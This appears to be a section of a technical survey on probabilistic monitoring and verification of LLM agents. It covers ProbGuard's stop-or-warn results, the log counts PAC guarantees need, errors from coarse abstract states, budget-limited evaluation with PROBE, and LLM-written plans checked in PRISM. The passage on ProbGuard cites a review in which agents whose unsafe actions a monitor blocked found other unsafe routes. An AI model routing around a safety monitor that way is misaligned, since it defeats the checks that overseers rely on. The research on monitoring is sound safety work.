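Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. They learned each chain from 30 logs per task.

| Response to a low probability of staying safe | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
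| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 gave the best safety figure, but the agent then completed only a tenth of its tasks, and a stopped agent misses every deadline. Warnings were a better compromise, with fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than stopping the agent at 0.5.

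The learned chain describes an agent that receives no warnings, so the computed probabilities may no longer apply once warnings change the agent's behaviour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a case in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

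Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car, whose controller isn't a language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three scenarios the average warning came less than a second before the violation. The longest average warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe test.

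AgentGuard, a system from 2025, also checks agents while they run. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) groups it with tools that address problems within a single run and notes that most work of this kind isn't connected to requirements, simulation and the evidence that auditors need.

### How many logs the guarantee requires

ProbGuard has a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned chain's result is within ε of the true chain's.

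The proof has two parts. First, with enough visits to every state, all the estimated transition probabilities are accurate with high confidence. Second, if each is off by at most η, the final result is off by at most B·η. ProbGuard computes B from the learned chain. To keep the final error within ε, the transition probabilities therefore have to be accurate to within ε/B, and the required number of visits grows with B².

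For the household tasks, B was between 1 and 481. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee required between 530 and 100,000 logs. For the car, B was between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time and the result depends on very rare transitions. For driving, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore used a weaker guarantee that covers a single property and requires 185 to 1,016 logs.

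All the experiments used only 30 logs, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge, so neither guarantee applies to the results above. For the same ε and δ, Okamoto's bound requires 185 complete rollouts to estimate a success rate directly. Even in the best case, the guarantee for the chain requires at least as many logs as this direct estimate.

### Small errors and long deadlines

A deadline makes the error simpler to bound. Suppose that for every state, the estimated distribution over next states is within 0.01 of the true one in total variation, meaning that the two distributions differ by at most 0.01 in the probability they assign to any set of next states.

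We can start the true chain and the learned chain in the same state and draw their random steps together so that they match as often as possible. While the chains are in the same state, their next steps match with probability at least 0.99, so they stay together for 50 steps with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. Only runs in which the chains separate can have different outcomes, so the two 50-step probabilities differ by at most 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39.

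An error this large is possible. Suppose a job takes 50 tool calls in a row, and each call has a 1% chance of ending the job in failure. If the learned chain puts this chance at 0, it predicts that the agent always meets a 50-step deadline, while the true probability is 0.605. The largest possible error grows with the deadline:

| Deadline (steps) | 10 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible error | 0.096 | 0.395 | 0.634 | 0.951 |

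Guaranteeing a 50-step error of at most 0.01 in this way requires an error per step of at most about 0.0002. By Okamoto's bound, that takes 46 million visits to a state with only two possible successors. Estimating the success rate directly to within 0.01 takes 18,445 rollouts, or at most 922,250 steps.

These are worst cases. Errors in different states can cancel out, and estimates of rare failures are much more accurate than Okamoto's bound implies. In the example with 50 tool calls, 299 flawless rollouts contain 14,950 flawless calls. If every call has the same chance of failure, these calls support the same claim as the 299 whole rollouts, that all 50 calls succeed with probability at least 0.99.

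### Grouped states can leave out too much

More data reduces errors in the transition probabilities, but it can't fix abstract states that leave out something important. Suppose a coding agent receives easy and hard bugs equally often. At each step, it fixes an easy bug with probability 0.9 and a hard bug with probability 0.1. The only abstract states are "working" and "fixed", which leave out the bug's difficulty.

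An easy bug takes 1.11 steps on average and a hard one takes 10. One bug of each kind therefore takes 11.11 steps in total, and the estimated probability of a fix at each step approaches 2/11.11 = 0.18. The learned chain then gives these results:

| Deadline (steps) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 24 | 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned chain | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| True probability | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.960 | 0.991 |

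If the required probability is 0.99, the agent passes a check on the learned chain with a 24-step deadline. The agent actually misses that deadline 4% of the time, four times the allowed rate, and would need a 38-step deadline to meet the requirement. A million more logs would only bring the estimate closer to 0.18.

The state "working" doesn't have the Markov property, because the chance of a fix depends on how long the agent has already been working. After a few steps, nearly all the unfixed bugs are hard. Splitting "working" into one state for easy bugs and one for hard bugs would correct the result, if the logs show which is which. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues point out that their guarantee doesn't cover errors from an inadequate abstraction.

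A tester can look for this problem by comparing the chain's predictions with whole rollouts that weren't used to build it. In this example, the agent fixes half the bugs in the first step, while the chain predicts 18%.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) takes the opposite approach and makes each state the complete text so far. This preserves the Markov property but creates a huge number of states, so the tool, LLMCHECKER, follows only the most likely next tokens and assigns the remaining probability to a single final state. The experiments used lookaheads of 2 to 10 tokens and produced up to 260,351 states. If the tool keeps 80% of the probability at each of five tokens, the texts it follows may account for only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the total. The computed probability of producing a gendered word, for example, is therefore a lower bound.

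### Counting whole runs

Counting how many rollouts finish by the deadline requires no abstract states. If the tester draws easy and hard bugs in the proportions the agent will face, the share fixed within 24 steps approaches the true value, 0.96, as the number of rollouts grows. For a single deadline and a fixed mix of tasks, counting is the safer method if the tester can run enough complete rollouts.

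Unlike an overall success rate, a learned chain gives a probability for every abstract state, which allows a monitor to warn during a run. The chain can also use logs that end halfway through a task, which a success rate can't.

The chain can also combine separate estimates of rare events. In the earlier example of a robot that misses its deadline only if two faults occur, each with probability 0.001, estimating the chance of a miss to within 10% took about 384 million rollouts. Estimating each fault's probability to within 10% takes only about 384,000 observations per fault. But multiplying the two estimates is correct only if the faults are independent, which can't be determined from separate counts.

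### Unknown probabilities and open choices

ProbGuard assigns a single probability to each transition and treats it as exact. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) instead account for the uncertainty in these probabilities throughout the calculation. Their method also works for MDPs without a fixed policy, so it can bound the best probability that any policy could achieve.

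The program computes a lower limit on each transition's probability by subtracting a margin for error from the observed share. These limits add up to less than 1. The program treats the leftover probability as certain failure when it computes a lower bound on success, and as certain success when it computes an upper bound.

For example, suppose the program has tried an action five times, with one success and four permanent failures. If the error probability for each limit is 0.1, the margin is 0.48. The action therefore fails with probability at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and its chance of success is at most 0.68. The lower bound on success is still 0, since 0.2 − 0.48 is negative. After 500 tries, the margin is below 0.05.

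The program uses these limits in value iteration and divides δ among all the transitions and rounds of calculation. It can stop at any time and return an interval that contains the best achievable probability with the chosen confidence.

Ashok and colleagues compute the probability of eventually reaching the goal, so their program has to recognise when a run is stuck forever, which requires a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. A deadline removes both requirements, and the 2020 algorithm by Wang, Roohi and colleagues handles properties with deadlines.

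The experiments covered 16 combinations of models and properties, with 30 minutes for each. The interval was narrower than 0.1 in six cases, but in five it ran from 0 to 1. When the program was also given the number of possible outcomes for each action, all 16 intervals were narrower than 0.1. On one model with 956 states, this information reduced the width of the interval from 1 to 0.

Developers of tool-using agents may have such information, for example that a tool can return only a result, an error or a timeout. But the method requires the program to observe the true state after every step. If the state "working" covers both easy and hard bugs, these intervals can be wrong too.

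### Runs that stop when the budget runs out

Testers often have to end long agent runs early to save money, which leaves some outcomes unknown. Suppose 100 runs have a deadline of 30 steps. Of these, 60 finish in time, 10 use all 30 steps without finishing, and the tester stops the other 30 after 20 steps. Ignoring the 30 stopped runs gives a success rate of 60/70, or 86%, but the share of all 100 runs that would have met the deadline could be between 60% and 90%.

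If the tester continues 10 of the 30 unfinished runs, chosen at random, and four of them finish in time, each of these four represents three runs. The estimate is then 60 + 12 = 72 successes out of 100.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses the same kind of weighting in a method called PROBE. Before each task, PROBE predicts an upper limit on the number of interactions the agent will need to succeed. A target share of tasks, such as 90%, should finish within their limits.

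PROBE then chooses at random whether to use some of its budget to run the task up to its limit. If the task had a 0.25 chance of being run and the agent exceeds the limit, the miss counts four times. PROBE raises later limits after misses and lowers them after successes. For tasks it doesn't run, it uses a predicted chance of a miss, and it uses the tasks it does run to correct for errors in these predictions. Poor predictions therefore make the estimated miss rate noisier but don't bias it.

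Maor Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software repairs, document searches and instruction following. The share of tasks that finished within their limits stayed close to the 90% target. Limits taken directly from a prediction model were too low, and those from a simpler weighting method were higher than necessary.

The proven guarantee is weaker than these results because it subtracts several terms from the 90%, including an allowance for chance. With 1,000 tasks, 95% confidence, and at least a 0.1 chance of each task running up to its limit, that allowance alone is about 25 percentage points.

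PROBE's limits differ from a deadline property in two ways. Each task has its own limit, whereas the deadline T is the same for every run. The 90% is also an average over a sequence of tasks, not the probability for any particular one. The average would be 90% if nine out of ten tasks always finished within their limits and the tenth never did. Like an average over start states, a success rate over a set of tasks can be high even when the agent always fails some of the tasks.

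The two kinds of result can still be combined. If 90% of tasks finish within their own limits, and 20% of tasks have limits above 30 steps, then at least 70% of tasks finish within 30 steps.

### Checking a plan that a language model has written

Checking a plan that a language model wrote in advance is another way to avoid slow model calls and long histories. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* for an agent that must visit three goals in order on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side.

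The plan is a list of rules that depend only on the current state. One rule allows moves that bring the agent closer to the next goal without risk of slipping into the obstacle's path. PRISM checks the list on a few small maps. If the list fails, the language model receives the states where it failed and the rules that applied there, and writes a new version. The rules refer to "the next goal" rather than to particular cells, so the same list can work on a new map. PRISM checks it on each new map before the agent uses it.

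Lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91% of new random maps and 89% of new maps with a common layout, compared with 77% and 60% for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Checking a stored list typically took 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds for writing a new one. Feedback from PRISM also helped, as the lists passed on only 77% of the random maps when the language model started afresh after each failure instead.

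The language models wrote the lists for Pac-Man games of 14 to 18 moves. None of the lists passed at 50 or 100 moves, where the probability of being caught by a ghost before the end of the game had to be at most 0.56. The 50-move test was very strict, since even the best possible policy would be caught with a probability only 0.009 below the limit.

The Pac-Man requirement concerns failure within a time limit, while the grid requirements concern reaching each goal eventually. Checking a delivery deadline on the grids would only require adding a step bound to the query, although lists that avoid risk by taking detours might then fail. The method also requires a model of each map with the correct probabilities, and a travel-booking agent on the open web has no such model.
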